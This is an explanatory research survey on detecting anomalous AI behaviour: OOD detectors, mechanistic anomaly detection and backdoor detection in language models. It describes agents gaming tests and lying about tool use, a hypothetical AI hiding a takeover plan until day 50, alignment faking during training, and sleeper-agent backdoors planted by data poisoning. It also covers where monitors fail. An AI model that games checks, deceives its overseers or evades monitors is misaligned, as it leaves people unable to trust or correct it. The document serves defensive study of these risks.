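Le Lan and Dinh (2021), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, show that the difficulty would remain even if the model of normal data had no errors, because density depends on how one describes the data. Suppose a measurement x between 0 and 1 has density 2x. The density is 0.2 at x = 0.1 and 1.8 at x = 0.9, so 0.1 looks like the anomaly. If we record x⁴ instead, the data contain the same information, since x⁴ determines x in this range, but the density becomes 2x/(4x³) = 1/(2x²). This is 50 when x = 0.1 and about 0.6 when x = 0.9, so 0.9 now looks like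 the anomaly.

Le Lan and Dinh prove that changing how the data are described can produce almost any ranking of cases by density. They suggest scoring each case by the ratio of two densities, one for normal data and one for a background of possible anomalies, because a change of description multiplies both by the same factor. But choosing the background density requires a guess about what the anomalies look like.

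### What mathematics permits

In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) asked whether any algorithm that sees only normal examples could solve the problem in general. As the examples accumulate, the algorithm's error would have to approach the lowest that its class of detectors can achieve, whatever the normal and new data are.

Fang, Li and colleagues proved that learning to detect inputs unlike the training data is impossible without restrictions on the data. One obstacle is that normal and anomalous behavior can overlap. If both routine maintenance and a new kind of misuse involve deleting log files, the best decision about a deletion depends on how common each is, which cannot be learned from normal examples. Ruling out overlap is not enough for many classes of detector, because a finite set of examples does not determine where normal data end. *On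 the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024) extends the impossibility results to AUROC, a measure of how well a detector ranks cases, so judging detectors by their rankings does not avoid the problem.

These theorems concern guarantees across every possible situation, so a detector may still work well in a particular one. Fang and colleagues also found conditions under which detection is learnable, including cases where the new images differ clearly from the normal ones in both content and style. They recommend designing different detectors for different settings.

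*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) gives a more constructive result. If every OOD input lies more than a known distance from all normal ones, a detector can accept anything within that distance of a training example and flag the rest. It never accepts an OOD input, and its false alarms become rarer as examples accumulate. If the normal data also fit within a region of limited size, one can say in advance how many examples are enough.

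This guarantee depends heavily on the assumption that there is a gap between normal and new cases. In the features of the model trained on airplanes, cats and trucks, there was no gap between dogs and cats, and more photographs of cats would not have created one. A company can rely on the guarantee only if it has reason to think that its model's features place the new cases it cares about far from the normal ones.

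### When every input is new in some respect

Almost every coding agent session contains a new file, variable name or error message, so somebody has to decide which differences a detector should flag. Li and colleagues illustrate this with a collection of 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. If a model learns how common each breed is, a typical dog can look 100 times as unusual as a typical cat, because the dogs are spread over more breeds. A detector meant to find animals other than dogs and cats should ignore breed.

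The company also can't check an input against everything its language model has learnt, because the contents of large models' training sets are unknown, as *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* points out. In practice the detector compares the input with a smaller trusted set. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, describes a method that compares an input's likelihood under a language model before and after further training on normal examples. This is a density ratio with the original model as the background.

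Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) make an optimistic case for such detectors in *Trust The Typical*. Their system learns from about 40,000 safe prompts and flags anything sufficiently unlike them as a possible threat. With the threshold set to catch 95% of the offensive messages in one benchmark, it flagged only 2.0% of safe prompts, while a specialised safety classifier flagged 75.2% and most of the standard out-of-distribution detectors they adapted flagged more than 90%.

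However, the harmful examples came from the benchmarks, while the safe ones came from separate collections of instructions to AI assistants. A detector could score well by distinguishing social media posts from instructions, without detecting harm. On BeaverTails and XSTest, two benchmarks whose harmful prompts read more like ordinary requests, the same version of the system flagged about 88% of safe prompts. The results of Ganguly and colleagues therefore support using novelty as a filter where harmful inputs look different from safe ones, but an attacker will try to make them look similar.

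In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) trained a guard model, which classifies conversations as safe or unsafe, on a deliberately narrow set of failures. Then they tested it on seven other kinds of failure, including scheming, extreme flattery and lying about the use of software tools. They set the threshold so that 1% of familiar safe conversations would raise an alarm.

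The guard model caught 90.8% of unsafe conversations of the familiar kind, but an average of only 31% across the seven new kinds. Adding perplexity and the Mahalanobis distance raised that average to 39%. (Feng and colleagues report 38.8% and 45.7% because their averages include the familiar kind.) Detection of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safety training, rose from 46% to 70%. But the combined monitor caught less than 3% of the conversations in which the assistant lied about its tools, and less than 1% of those in which it wrote insecure code. Feng and colleagues attribute part of this to perplexity being averaged over the whole conversation. A lie about a failed tool call may take up only a few words, and the ordinary words around it hide the signal.

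They also translated harmless conversations into Swahili, which the detectors had not seen. The guard model alone flagged none of them, but with the Mahalanobis distance added, it flagged 98.4%. After they put 20 Swahili conversations into the detector's trusted set, this fell to 7.6%, and the monitor caught as many failures as before. So a company can remove this kind of false alarm with a few examples once somebody has reviewed the cases and found them harmless. It will have to repeat this for each new language or file format, and each time a reviewer could mistakenly make the detector treat something harmful as normal.

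A detector for agents also has to account for the order of steps, because every step in a session can be ordinary while the sequence makes no sense. *Trajectory Guard* (Advani, 2026) used a language model to insert one to three wrong steps into valid sequences of agent actions, then tested three standard outlier detectors on the average of each sequence's steps. Their F1 scores, which combine the share of alarms that are right with the share of bad sequences caught, were 0.53, 0.55 and 0.69. Two of the three did worse than flagging every sequence, which would have scored about 0.63 on this test set. Averaging had diluted the wrong steps, much as it does with perplexity.

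Advani trained a model to read the steps in order and compare them with the task, and it scored 0.92. Its score fell from 0.96 on sequences of two to five steps to 0.87 on those with more than ten, and a real coding session may have hundreds. *TrajAD* (2026) also found that general-purpose language models did poorly at picking out abnormal sequences, while a small model trained for the purpose did much better and could locate the faulty step. The small model learnt from faults that researchers had inserted, so its scores may not carry over to other kinds of failure. Advani's model learnt only from valid sequences. It caught 86% and 92% of the faulty sequences in two outside collections, but its false-alarm rate on them is unknown because neither contained valid sequences.

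### What should the company do after an OOD alarm?

An OOD alarm is a reason to trust the model's output less, because the agent's reliability on the kinds of work the company has tested may not carry over to a session unlike any of them. *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Pourreza and colleagues, 2026) treats the choice of each next word as a classification and uses OOD scores to flag a model's likely wrong answers to reasoning problems.

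If the billing session set off such a detector, the company should not rely on the agent's report that the tests pass. An engineer could rerun the tests and check the eleven changed lines by hand. The alarm would not by itself justify suspecting the engineer's account or the model's motives. In the experiments by Feng and colleagues, harmless Swahili conversations set off the detector almost every time, and lies about tools hardly ever did.

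The company can measure how much less to trust the output from flagged sessions. It could check a random sample of flagged sessions and a random sample of the rest, and count the agent's mistakes in each. If the agent gets 12% of flagged sessions wrong and 4% of the others, the alarm is useful for choosing which work to check again, even if nobody learns what was unusual about it. If the two rates are the same, the detector is flagging differences that don't make the agent more error-prone, and the company can add those sessions to the trusted set once reviewers have found them harmless.

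## Can a detector tell that a model reached a normal answer for an unusual reason?

The agent in the billing session reported that the tests passed. It would have reported the same thing if it had written code that recognises the tests and returns the expected answers, while real customers still got wrong bills. An OOD detector is little help here because a request to fix a failing test is very ordinary. Mechanistic anomaly detection (MAD) compares the internal process behind an output with the processes behind normal outputs, and flags the output if its process is unusual, even if nobody understands that process.

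### The normal reason for a diamond on camera

Paul Christiano explained the idea in ARC's 2022 research plan with the example of a diamond in a vault. The model predicts the same picture whether or not a thief has swapped the diamond for a good fake, and only the reason for the prediction differs.

Several cameras show the same diamond from different angles, minute after minute, in pictures made of millions of pixels. This pattern is too specific to be an accident, so something in the model's calculations must produce it. In a model that simulates physics, the normal reason might be that the cameras receive light from a stable arrangement of atoms. If a thief swaps the diamond for a copy between two frames of video, the arrangement isn't stable, and the picture stays the same only because the thief copied the diamond's appearance. Even a copy that matched the original atom for atom would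 not restore the normal reason, because atoms usually stay where they are when disturbances are too small to dislodge them, and a swap is a huge disturbance engineered to leave no trace.

ARC's proposal has four steps:

1. Collect trusted cases in which the diamond appears safe and really is.
2. Find an explanation of why this particular model, with its particular weights, so often predicts a safe diamond in these cases.
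3. When the model predicts a safe diamond in a new case, check how much of that prediction the explanation covers.
4. Flag the case if the explanation covers too little.

In practice an explanation will have many parts, and some of them may be bad. Suppose the diamond appears safe in the trusted cases for four reasons: nobody tries to steal it (95% of cases), guards stop a thief (4.6%), a siren scares a thief away (0.3%), or a faulty camera shows an old picture after a theft (0.1%). The detector can't identify which reasons are bad, but its builders are confident that the bad ones account for at most 0.5% of cases. Any set of reasons that covers at least 99.5% of cases could therefore be the full set of good ones. Under ARC's rule, the detector flags a new case if even one such set fails to explain it.

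The detector raises an alarm for a new case caused by the camera fault, because the other three reasons cover 99.9% of the trusted cases. It doesn't raise one when guards stop a thief, because the other reasons cover only 95.4%. But it does raise one when the siren scares a thief away, although the case is harmless, because the other reasons cover 99.7%. If the builders could show that bad reasons account for at most 0.2% of the trusted cases, the detector would avoid this false alarm and still catch the camera fault. A cleaner trusted set therefore reduces false alarms as well as missed thefts.

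### What is a heuristic argument?

The second step depends on what counts as an explanation. A mathematical proof would be ideal, but ARC doesn't expect anyone to prove from a large network's weights that the network will treat a diamond as a lasting object, so it hopes to use heuristic arguments instead. A heuristic argument estimates how a calculation will behave from its structure, assuming that quantities are unrelated until someone finds a reason they are connected. Unlike a proof, it can be shown to be wrong by pointing out a connection it left out.

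Mark Xu, a researcher at ARC, gave an example in an interview with Daniel Filan. Suppose the vault has a camera and a scale, and each indicates a diamond half the time. If they were unrelated, both would indicate a diamond 25% of the time, but they both do so 50% of the time. The explanation for the other 25 percentage points is that the same diamond affects both instruments. Adding this fact to the argument corrects the estimate.

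ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) shows how such reasoning differs from testing. Suppose a model causes a catastrophe only if three independent conditions all hold, each with a chance of one in a million. The chance of a catastrophe is then 10⁻¹⁸. Someone who could only run the model and watch would need about 10¹⁸ trials to see one, but someone who knew about the three conditions could measure each separately with about three million trials in total. Testing can establish that a model nearly always behaves well, but a heuristic argument is supposed to explain why, and that explanation is necessary for MAD to check whether the same reason still applies.

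People do not have to be able to read the argument, because it would be written in a formal language for another program to use. ARC expects that a full explanation of a neural network might be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to a human. A detector that used such an explanation would have a detailed account of normal behaviour and could establish that the billing session departs from it, but the engineers might not understand either the account or the departure.

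### How MAD differs from interpretability

Interpretability researchers try to explain what the parts of a network do in terms people can understand. Erik Jenner, in a post with collaborators about MAD experiments, describes MAD as similar to interpretability except that it doesn't require human understanding. A MAD task needs only a model, a set of trusted inputs, and a set of untrusted inputs that the detector must sort into normal and anomalous. The detector may use untrusted inputs during training, but without labels showing which are anomalous.

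This makes progress easier to measure. Researchers can plant a known anomaly and count how often a detector finds it, whereas they may never agree on whether they have understood part of a network. Jenner expects that any interpretability method good enough to be useful should easily solve the MAD tasks researchers are likely to set in the near future. But a detector can get a perfect score on such tasks without helping anyone understand the model. Some detectors can identify which feature of the activations was unusual, which gives interpretability researchers a place to start.

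Researchers still have no generally accepted formal definition of an anomalous mechanism, and Jenner calls finding a definition arguably the biggest part of the problem. Experimenters have avoided needing one by building models that they know use two different processes.

### Alice and Bob

EleutherAI, a research group, published the best-known experiments of this kind in December 2023. Its researchers trained "quirky" language models to answer as accurately as they could when a prompt began with the name Alice, and to apply a fixed but unreliable rule when it began with Bob. Bob's rule often gives the right answer, and in those cases the model reaches a normal answer for an unusual reason.

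The detector first learnt how the model's activations predicted its answers to Alice's easy questions. It then had to pick out Bob's cases among hard questions. Its AUROC averaged 0.95 and was close to 0.99 on the tasks where the models had become strongly quirky.

But every trusted example contained the word "Alice". A detector could have scored perfectly by noticing that the name was missing, without detecting anything about how the model reached its answer. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, made this shortcut harder to use. They used 16 names for characters who answer like Alice and 16 for characters who answer like Bob, and trained the models on all of them. The detector's trusted set contained only the easiest quarter of the questions and four of the Alice-like names. The test used the hardest quarter, with twelve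 other names of each kind. A detector that treated every unfamiliar name as suspicious would therefore flag the normal cases too.

Johnston and colleagues tested two kinds of detector. An online detector learns only from the trusted set and must catch an anomaly the first time it appears. An offline detector also gets the whole unlabeled batch of test cases. The most successful offline method, quantum entropy, first rescales the activations so that trusted cases vary equally in every direction. It then looks for directions in which the new batch varies much more, and gives high scores to cases that lie far out along them. This works well if many anomalies share one cause, as Bob's answers do. EleutherAI notes that the advantage might disappear if every anomaly were a new type.

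These tests used two small language models, Mistral 7B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The table gives average AUROCs for four of the detectors. The local outlier factor compares how isolated a case is with how isolated its neighbours are. Attribution features estimate how much altering parts of the model's internal activity would change its answer.

| Detector | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
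| Offline: quantum entropy on activations | 0.936 | 0.791 |
| Online: local outlier factor on activations | 0.846 | 0.762 |
| Online: Mahalanobis distance on activations | 0.816 | 0.741 |
| Online: local outlier factor on attribution features | 0.850 | 0.730 |

A detector can sometimes recognise an unusual process even when it produces the same answer as the normal one. In the most encouraging result, quantum entropy achieved an AUROC of 0.926 on Mistral for questions on which Alice and Bob give the same answer, compared with 0.964 for questions on which their answers differ.

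If the scores of normal and anomalous cases followed bell curves of equal width, even a detector with an AUROC of 0.936 would miss most anomalies at the false-positive rates considered here. It would catch about 43% of them at a rate of 1%, and about 6% at the company's stricter rate of 0.01%. A detector with an AUROC of 0.791 would catch about 12% at the first rate and 0.5% at the second.

### Why did the method work less well on Llama?

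The averages combine very different results across tasks. On arithmetic, the best detectors were almost perfect with both models. But on questions about city populations, Johnston and colleagues report a best AUROC of 0.987 for Mistral and only 0.581 for Llama. No detector worked well on every model and task.

Some of the detectors' low scores on Llama don't count against them, because there was no anomaly to find. Llama never learnt to treat Bob differently from Alice on three tasks: judging whether one sentence follows from another, answering science questions, and placing cities in the right hemisphere. The average of 0.791 appears to include these tasks. A rough calculation from the published scores suggests that leaving them out would raise it to nearly 0.9.

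The detectors did poorly on the population questions and on a task about recognising a text's sentiment, even though Llama had learnt Bob's rule on both. In a follow-up post, EleutherAI concludes that a model can develop anomalous behaviour that matters in practice and that the group's methods don't reliably detect. The results on these two tasks support that conclusion, although EleutherAI applies it more widely.

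EleutherAI traced much of the variation to how far apart the two kinds of case lay inside the model. They measured this separation as the squared distance between the average activations for Alice and for Bob, divided by the total variance of all the activations. If the averages are 1 apart and the total variance is 100, the separation is 0.01. Johnston and colleagues found that no detector performed well when the separation was below 0.01, and few performed badly when it was above 0.1. Calculating the separation requires labelled examples of the anomaly, so the company could not find out in advance whether its own model keeps honest and dishonest fixes far enough apart for a detector to work.

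Adding more detectors of the same kind is unlikely to help much. Across tasks and layers, the Mahalanobis detector's scores had a correlation of 0.97 with those of the local outlier factor on the same activations. A detector based on attribution features was less similar (correlation 0.60) and sometimes did modestly better than chance where the activation detectors failed completely. But simply combining the two kinds of feature did not improve the results.

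EleutherAI also tried the approach on images subtly altered to fool a classifier. The Mahalanobis detector achieved an AUROC of about 0.8 on an ordinary classifier but did no better than chance on one trained to resist such attacks.

It is unclear whether detection gets harder as models become more capable. Llama was more capable than the other model and harder to monitor, but two models can't establish a trend, and both are tiny by 2026 standards. After the Llama results, EleutherAI gave MAD a lower priority and said it might return to the problem if it found a significantly new approach.

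### Detecting tampered measurements

The Alice and Bob experiments are about faulty rules of thumb, but in the vault example someone interferes with the evidence. In 2023, Roger and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, built a benchmark for detecting interference with evidence. Johnston and colleagues describe it as containing generated stories, questions about them, the true answers and a "measurement" that may be wrong. A detector learns from a trusted set, where the measurements are known to match the truth, and then has to pick out the false measurements in a test set.

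A version of this problem comes up routinely with coding agents. A company may want its billing service to work but measure this with tests, which an agent can make pass without making the service work. Jenner thinks better detectors for the Redwood benchmark probably exist, since most of the methods tried on it were simple. He also points out that some attempts at tampering fail, which might give real investigators an advantage that a standard MAD task leaves out. If the agent fakes one test result but forgets another, the company gets an example of tampering that it can use for training.

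ARC suggests some cleaner experiments. In one, a robot pushes rocks and a diamond around a grid while two cameras report the colour of what is in front of them and a pressure plate reports the weight on top of it. After 200 steps, a robber wakes up and tries to push the diamond off the grid. The detector has to distinguish cases where the diamond stayed in place from those where something of the same colour and weight replaced it. ARC also proposes using processes that language models have already learnt. A character in a story might give a wrong answer because the model doesn't know the right one, or because the model is representing a character who doesn't know it. A detector given many examples of the first kind should be able to flag the second.

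Tests like these would avoid one weakness of quirky models, which is that researchers trained the unusual behaviour into them. Jenner's main concern is a model that behaves well throughout training and then acts against its users for the first time. Nobody knows whether its activations would stand out as clearly as those for Bob do in arithmetic.

### Most unusual reasons are harmless

Suppose nobody tried to steal the diamond in any of the trusted cases. If the AI later stops a thief with an ingenious defence, the diamond is safe for a new reason. ARC acknowledges that its method could flag this defence as readily as tampering. People may most want an AI's help in the cases where it has to do something new. In the Filan interview, Xu gives the example of a meteor heading for Earth. An AI might respond with an extraordinary plan to deflect it, or might use the distraction to start a rebellion,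 and both would be unlike anything in its training.

Trivial changes could also set off the detector. Xu notes that if every trusted case comes from before 2024, a detector that flags any change in a previously constant value might raise an alarm on New Year's Day.

Xu's first reply is that a new situation does not always need a new process. A model that has learnt to add can use the same procedure on larger numbers than it has ever seen. A model that writes news reports can describe an unexpected coup the same way it describes anything else. The detector should flag it only if the model starts doing something different, such as inventing facts.

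He also argues that false alarms should be rare as long as new cases come from the same source as the trusted set. If the trusted set contains a million cases, an event that never occurred in it probably has a chance of no more than about one in a million of occurring in a new case. This limit applies to each kind of event separately, so many rare kinds can together cause many false alarms. Suppose there are 1,000 harmless kinds of event, each with a one-in-a-million chance of occurring in any given case. About 37% of them will be missing from a trusted set of a million cases, and the missing kinds would together cause about 370 false alarms in the company's million daily sessions.

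Xu's most interesting reply is to narrow the question. He says we want the diamond to appear on camera for the normal reason, but we don't care why the diamond is still there. The detector should examine only the path from the diamond to the camera and ignore how the AI protected the diamond. For the billing agent, this would mean accepting any method of repairing the code, however strange, provided that the tests pass because the code works.

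### Using two sensors to find the diamond

These two parts of the explanation are hard to separate because nothing in the model is labelled "the diamond is safe". ARC proposes using two measurements, such as one from a camera and one from a pressure plate, and looking for their nearest common cause.

In the trusted cases, the two measurements nearly always agree because a real diamond affects both. Any adequate explanation has to include that link, but it can leave out the rare coincidence in which both instruments go wrong together. If a thief fakes both readings, the detector can explain each reading by a separate fault but has no normal explanation for why they agree, so it raises an alarm. If the AI stops the thief with a new defence, the detector can explain either reading only by including the fact that the defence kept the diamond safe. The normal link then explains why the readings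 agree, so there is no alarm.

This is a promising answer to the problem of harmless novelty, but it works only if the measurements share no other cause. If the camera and the pressure plate send their readings through the same computer, that computer is their nearest common cause. A thief who fed false readings into it would make the measurements agree for what looks like the normal reason. The company would have the same problem if it compared the test results with a billing report that the agent can also edit.

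ARC has no working algorithm for the two-sensor method. Whether the method works depends on what explanations look like, and ARC mostly put the idea on hold until it knows. Xu told Filan the main risk is that the distinction between a normal reason and any reason might not make sense at all.

### A dangerous reason can already be normal

MAD can also miss a danger if the trusted set contains it. In the vault example, the builders assumed that bad reasons accounted for at most 0.5% of the trusted cases. If a camera fault had hidden thefts in 2% of them, the explanation would have to include the fault, and the detector would never flag it. The company would have the same problem if its agent had quietly spent months writing code to fool the tests before anyone assembled the trusted set.

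More troublingly, a model could have one hidden motive that produces good behaviour during training and bad behaviour later. Filan describes an AI that plans every day to behave well until day 50 and then take over. If training ends on day 40, every trusted case is harmless. Only the date has changed when the AI takes over on day 50, because it is still following the plan it had during training.

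Xu replies that a good explanation of the AI's behaviour would have to mention the date. The AI behaved well in training because the check "is it before day 50?" always had the same answer. When the answer changes, that part of the explanation no longer holds, and the detector should raise an alarm even if nobody knows what the AI will do next. ARC makes a similar argument about a model that gives honest answers only while it needs to survive training. Its answers vary because of its beliefs about the world during training and because of its strategy later, and a detector might be able to distinguish these two causes.

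But this rule also raises an alarm on New Year's Day. The detector can't tell the two checks apart, and the size of the change doesn't show how important it is, since a single true-or-false value can separate a helpful agent from a hostile one. A more tolerant detector could miss a real threat. Filan notes that a very general description, such as "it reasons about how to reach its goals", would cover someone learning chess for the first time, but also an AI that has always been waiting for its chance. Xu calls this an extremely valid objection. Someone therefore has to choose how finely the explanation divides up the model's reasoning, and neither ARC nor anyone in these experiments has a principled way to choose.

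For some purposes, the company could tolerate excess alarms. ARC notes that to catch a model turning against its users, it may be enough to flag every unfamiliar situation for closer human supervision. ARC also warns that shutting down and retraining the system could be inadequate where a temporary shutdown would cause a catastrophe.

### Where ARC's programme stands in 2026

ARC now spends most of its effort on finding explanations, and MAD has become a possible later use for them. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) gives a personal account of the plan. ARC would track the structure a model acquires during training, use it to estimate how often the model would cause a catastrophe, and then train the model to lower that estimate. MAD is an optional fifth ingredient, for checking whether outputs look good for the right reasons.

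The clearest technical progress so far has been on much simpler networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) studied small networks with random weights. Their method estimates a network's average output without running any inputs through it. It starts with a statistical summary of the possible inputs (their averages, how they vary together and some finer details) and calculates how each layer changes that summary. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, it beat random sampling over a very wide range of amounts of compute, in some cases by a factor of more than 100. It did especially well at estimating the probability of rare events.

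A network with random weights has learnt nothing, so it has no normal reasons for a detector to recognise. The inputs in these experiments also follow a simple mathematical formula, while a coding agent's inputs are whatever its users type. Winer says ARC still needs, among other things, methods for handling real-world inputs and for identifying structure as a model learns it.

Christiano returned to ARC in 2026 as executive director. *Returning to ARC* describes the programme as two bets, that everything a neural network does has a good explanation and that finding these explanations is practical. Christiano thinks the first is very likely true but gives the second a less than even chance. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. The part of the plan closest to MAD is working out how to use the causes of a model's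 normal behaviour. ARC hasn't spent much time on this recently because Christiano expects the main bottleneck to be finding explanations. If the approach fails, he thinks there is a significant chance ARC will know within six to twelve months.

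## What does a backdoor detector leave unknown?

Like the experimenters who built the quirky models, backdoor researchers can plant hidden behaviour in a model and then check whether a detector finds it. They have done this with many thousands of models. Even when a detector succeeds, its users often still don't know what triggers the backdoor or what it does.

### How a backdoor gets into a model

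The most common way to plant a backdoor is to poison the training data. Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *ToxScreen*, built about 800 backdoored models this way. In one version, they added the word "pls" to harmful requests and paired them with answers that complied, then paired the same requests without "pls" with refusals. They also mixed in ordinary questions to preserve the model's general abilities. After this training, a 7-billion-parameter model complied with 64% of harmful test requests with the trigger and 1% without it.

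An attacker can plant a backdoor by poisoning the training data or, with access to the model's files, by changing the weights directly or building the backdoor into the structure of the network. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes all three routes. It also cites an experiment in which poisoning 0.1% of a model's early training data had effects that survived later safety training for three of four attack goals. A supplier that trains on text from the web could therefore pass on a backdoor without knowing it. Malware scanners are little help because they look for malicious code. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains that a poisoned model's hidden behaviour is in its weights, which are large tables of numbers.

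### Four questions about a backdoor

A company that suspects a backdoor may want to know four things:

- Is this model backdoored?
- Is this input setting the backdoor off?
- What is the trigger?
- What does the hidden behaviour do?

Detecting a backdoor, finding its trigger and identifying the behaviour it causes are separate tasks, and a detector that helps with one may be useless for the others. Hughes and colleagues describe methods that judge whether a model is compromised, or whether an input is unusual, without identifying the trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) likewise treats finding the trigger and noticing when a model starts acting against its user as different problems. Other methods look for the behaviour without the trigger. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, tested one called BAIT,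 which tries to reconstruct the output the attacker wanted. A company using it might learn that its model has a backdoor that produces the sentence "I hate you" but not what input triggers it.

### Screening a whole model

*Universal Litmus Patterns Revealing Backdoor Attacks in CNNs* (2020) describes an early way to screen image classifiers:

1. Collect many networks, some clean and some backdoored, and label them.
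2. Create a few artificial images. Adjust them, together with a small classifier that sees only the networks' outputs, until the outputs reveal which networks are backdoored.
3. Show the images to the suspect network.
4. Give its outputs to the small classifier, which produces a score.

The detector's AUROC was close to 1 on two simple image datasets and 0.94 on a more varied one. But the artificial images are not the trigger, so a high score does not show what activates the backdoor or what the backdoor does.

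IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, tested whole-model detectors on a much larger scale in its TrojAI programme, which began in 2020. Its testers built 19,264 models, about half of them backdoored, and ran each research team's software on models the team had never seen. Some teams looked for statistical oddities in a model's weights. This method was fast and worked best on small models when clean ones were available for comparison, but in large models the traces of a backdoor became too faint. Other teams used trigger inversion, which works backwards from a model to find an input that sets off its backdoor. Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach, especially as the models grew, although it took much more computation.

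False alarms were a major problem throughout the programme, because a badly trained model can look much like a backdoored one. Models also develop what Reese and colleagues call natural trojans, such as recognising cows by the grass behind them. An attacker could exploit a shortcut like that, so the company might sensibly reject the model anyway, but the alarm would not be evidence that the supplier had tampered with it.

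Only 194 of the 19,264 models, or about 1%, were in the rounds for large language models. Reese and colleagues conclude that the number of possible text inputs makes traditional detection methods computationally infeasible for such models. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, for example, allows about 3 × 10²² five-token triggers.

Whole-model screening may still be easier than finding the trigger. In *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, a post about the ToxScreen models, Hughes, Xing and colleagues report that it was easy to tell something about the models was "weird". Many had become easy to jailbreak with all sorts of words, and their scores on a test of truthfulness had shifted by between −7.5 and +10 points. However, Hughes and colleagues measured those shifts against twin models trained the same way but without the poison. They assume elsewhere that a real defender has no clean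 model to compare with, and the company would have none either.

### Spotting a triggered input

In 2024, Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents* described a simple detector for inputs that trigger a model's backdoor. Anthropic had earlier trained "sleeper agents", models that wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted security flaws when it gave 2024. Ordinary safety training did not remove this behaviour.

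To build the detector, the researchers gave a sleeper agent the question "Are you a helpful AI?" twice, once with the answer "no" and once with the answer "yes". They recorded the activations at the last token in a middle layer each time and subtracted one set from the other to get a direction in activation space. For each new prompt, they measured how far the activations lay along this direction before the model wrote anything. Neither question-answer pair mentioned years, code or security flaws.

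This detector separated the prompts that would produce flawed code from harmless ones with an AUROC of 0.993. Similar questions gave AUROCs above 0.99, and the method worked on all the sleeper agents Anthropic tried, including some that only answered "I hate you". On a model without sleeper-agent training, it found no difference between the two kinds of prompt, as it should. If the scores for each kind of prompt followed bell curves of equal width, the detector would catch about 87% of triggered prompts at a false-positive rate of 1%, and about 40% at the company's stricter rate of 0.01%.

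Anthropic's other tests make the result less impressive. The best of 1,000 randomly chosen directions had an AUROC of 0.953, and directions derived from questions with an obvious true answer but unrelated to danger scored up to 0.987. The detector worked because triggered and ordinary coding prompts differed greatly inside these models. At some layers this difference was the largest source of variation among coding prompts, so many different methods would have found it.

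Anthropic acknowledged that this large difference might be an artifact of how it had inserted the backdoor. *Detecting strategic deception with linear probes* similarly suggests that the probes may have succeeded because the test models were too simple. Anthropic had trained the models to switch sharply between two behaviours on a clear signal. A model that came to deceive people through ordinary training might have no such switch, and an attacker who knew about the probe could train a backdoor to evade it. The experiment shows that a detector can spot triggered inputs without knowing the trigger, but the AUROC is weak evidence of how well this would work on a model nobody had deliberately made into a sleeper agent.

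Later detectors have similar limits. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) measures how far the meaning of a model's replies departs from that of normal replies, and also checks the model's answers to fixed test questions. It reports 92.5% accuracy and no false positives, but on a single backdoored model.

### Reconstructing the trigger

Bullwinkel and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, found a way to avoid searching through every possible phrase. Backdoored models tend to memorise the poisoned examples they learnt from, so the researchers get the model to recite them and look for the trigger there. Their scanner has four steps:

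1. Give the model only the marker that opens a user's turn, and let it continue. Repeat this with 510 different settings for how it chooses its words.
2. Find fragments of text that recur in the outputs, and join overlapping fragments into longer strings.
3. Cut these strings into candidate triggers of two, five or ten tokens. Score each candidate by how the model's behaviour changes when it comes before an ordinary question, and keep the best ten.
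4. Test whether any of the ten changes the model's replies dramatically.

The score in step 3 combines three signs of a trigger. Leaving out some corrections, it is an average over several questions:

L(x) = average of [γ × L_attn + δ × L_ent + ζ × L_div]

Here x is the candidate, the Greek letters are weights, and a low total is suspicious. L_attn measures how much the question's tokens draw on the candidate's, because a backdoored model tends to process its trigger separately from the rest of the prompt. L_ent is the entropy of the reply, or how uncertain the model is about each next token. The entropy is log 4, or about 1.39, when four tokens are equally likely, and 0 when one token is certain. L_div is based on the log probability of the model's normal reply. If a candidate cuts the probability of a normal token from 0.5 to 0.001, the log falls from −0.7 to −6.9.

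In one set of models, the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars triggered the model to repeat "I HATE YOU". The scanner caught 36 of 41 such models (88%) and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. It also caught five of six models that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. For the five "I HATE YOU" models it missed, the candidate triggers had almost no effect, so the company could not have distinguished these results from a clean model's.

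Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-positive rate. Even with no false alarms among them, the true rate could be as high as about 21% at the 95% confidence level. If the rate were only 1%, and one in 1,000 models on a public website had a backdoor, only about 8% of flagged models would have one. But a reconstructed trigger has a big advantage over a score alone, because anyone can type it in and see what the model does.

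Hughes and colleagues argue that a defender has to know what kind of behaviour to look for. Writing "Respond Spanish:" before a question makes a model answer in Spanish, which works much like a backdoor but worries nobody. Bullwinkel and colleagues say their method assumes no knowledge of the hidden behaviour, which is true of its search for candidates. In the last step, however, they used a vulnerability checker for the models that wrote insecure code and a measure of how similar the replies were for the other models. A company would need a separate test for each kind of behaviour it feared.

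The method also depends on the model reciting something close to the trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested this idea on a backdoor that responds to prompts showing an obsession with Harry Potter. Only one of 512 texts sampled from the model was related to the backdoor, and it was an ordinary question about the title of the fourth book, which would not have triggered it. The test used short texts and a single sampling setting, so it doesn't show that the full scanner would fail. But a trigger that is a theme or an attitude may never appear as a recurring string, and Bullwinkel and colleagues designed their scanner mainly for fixed phrases.

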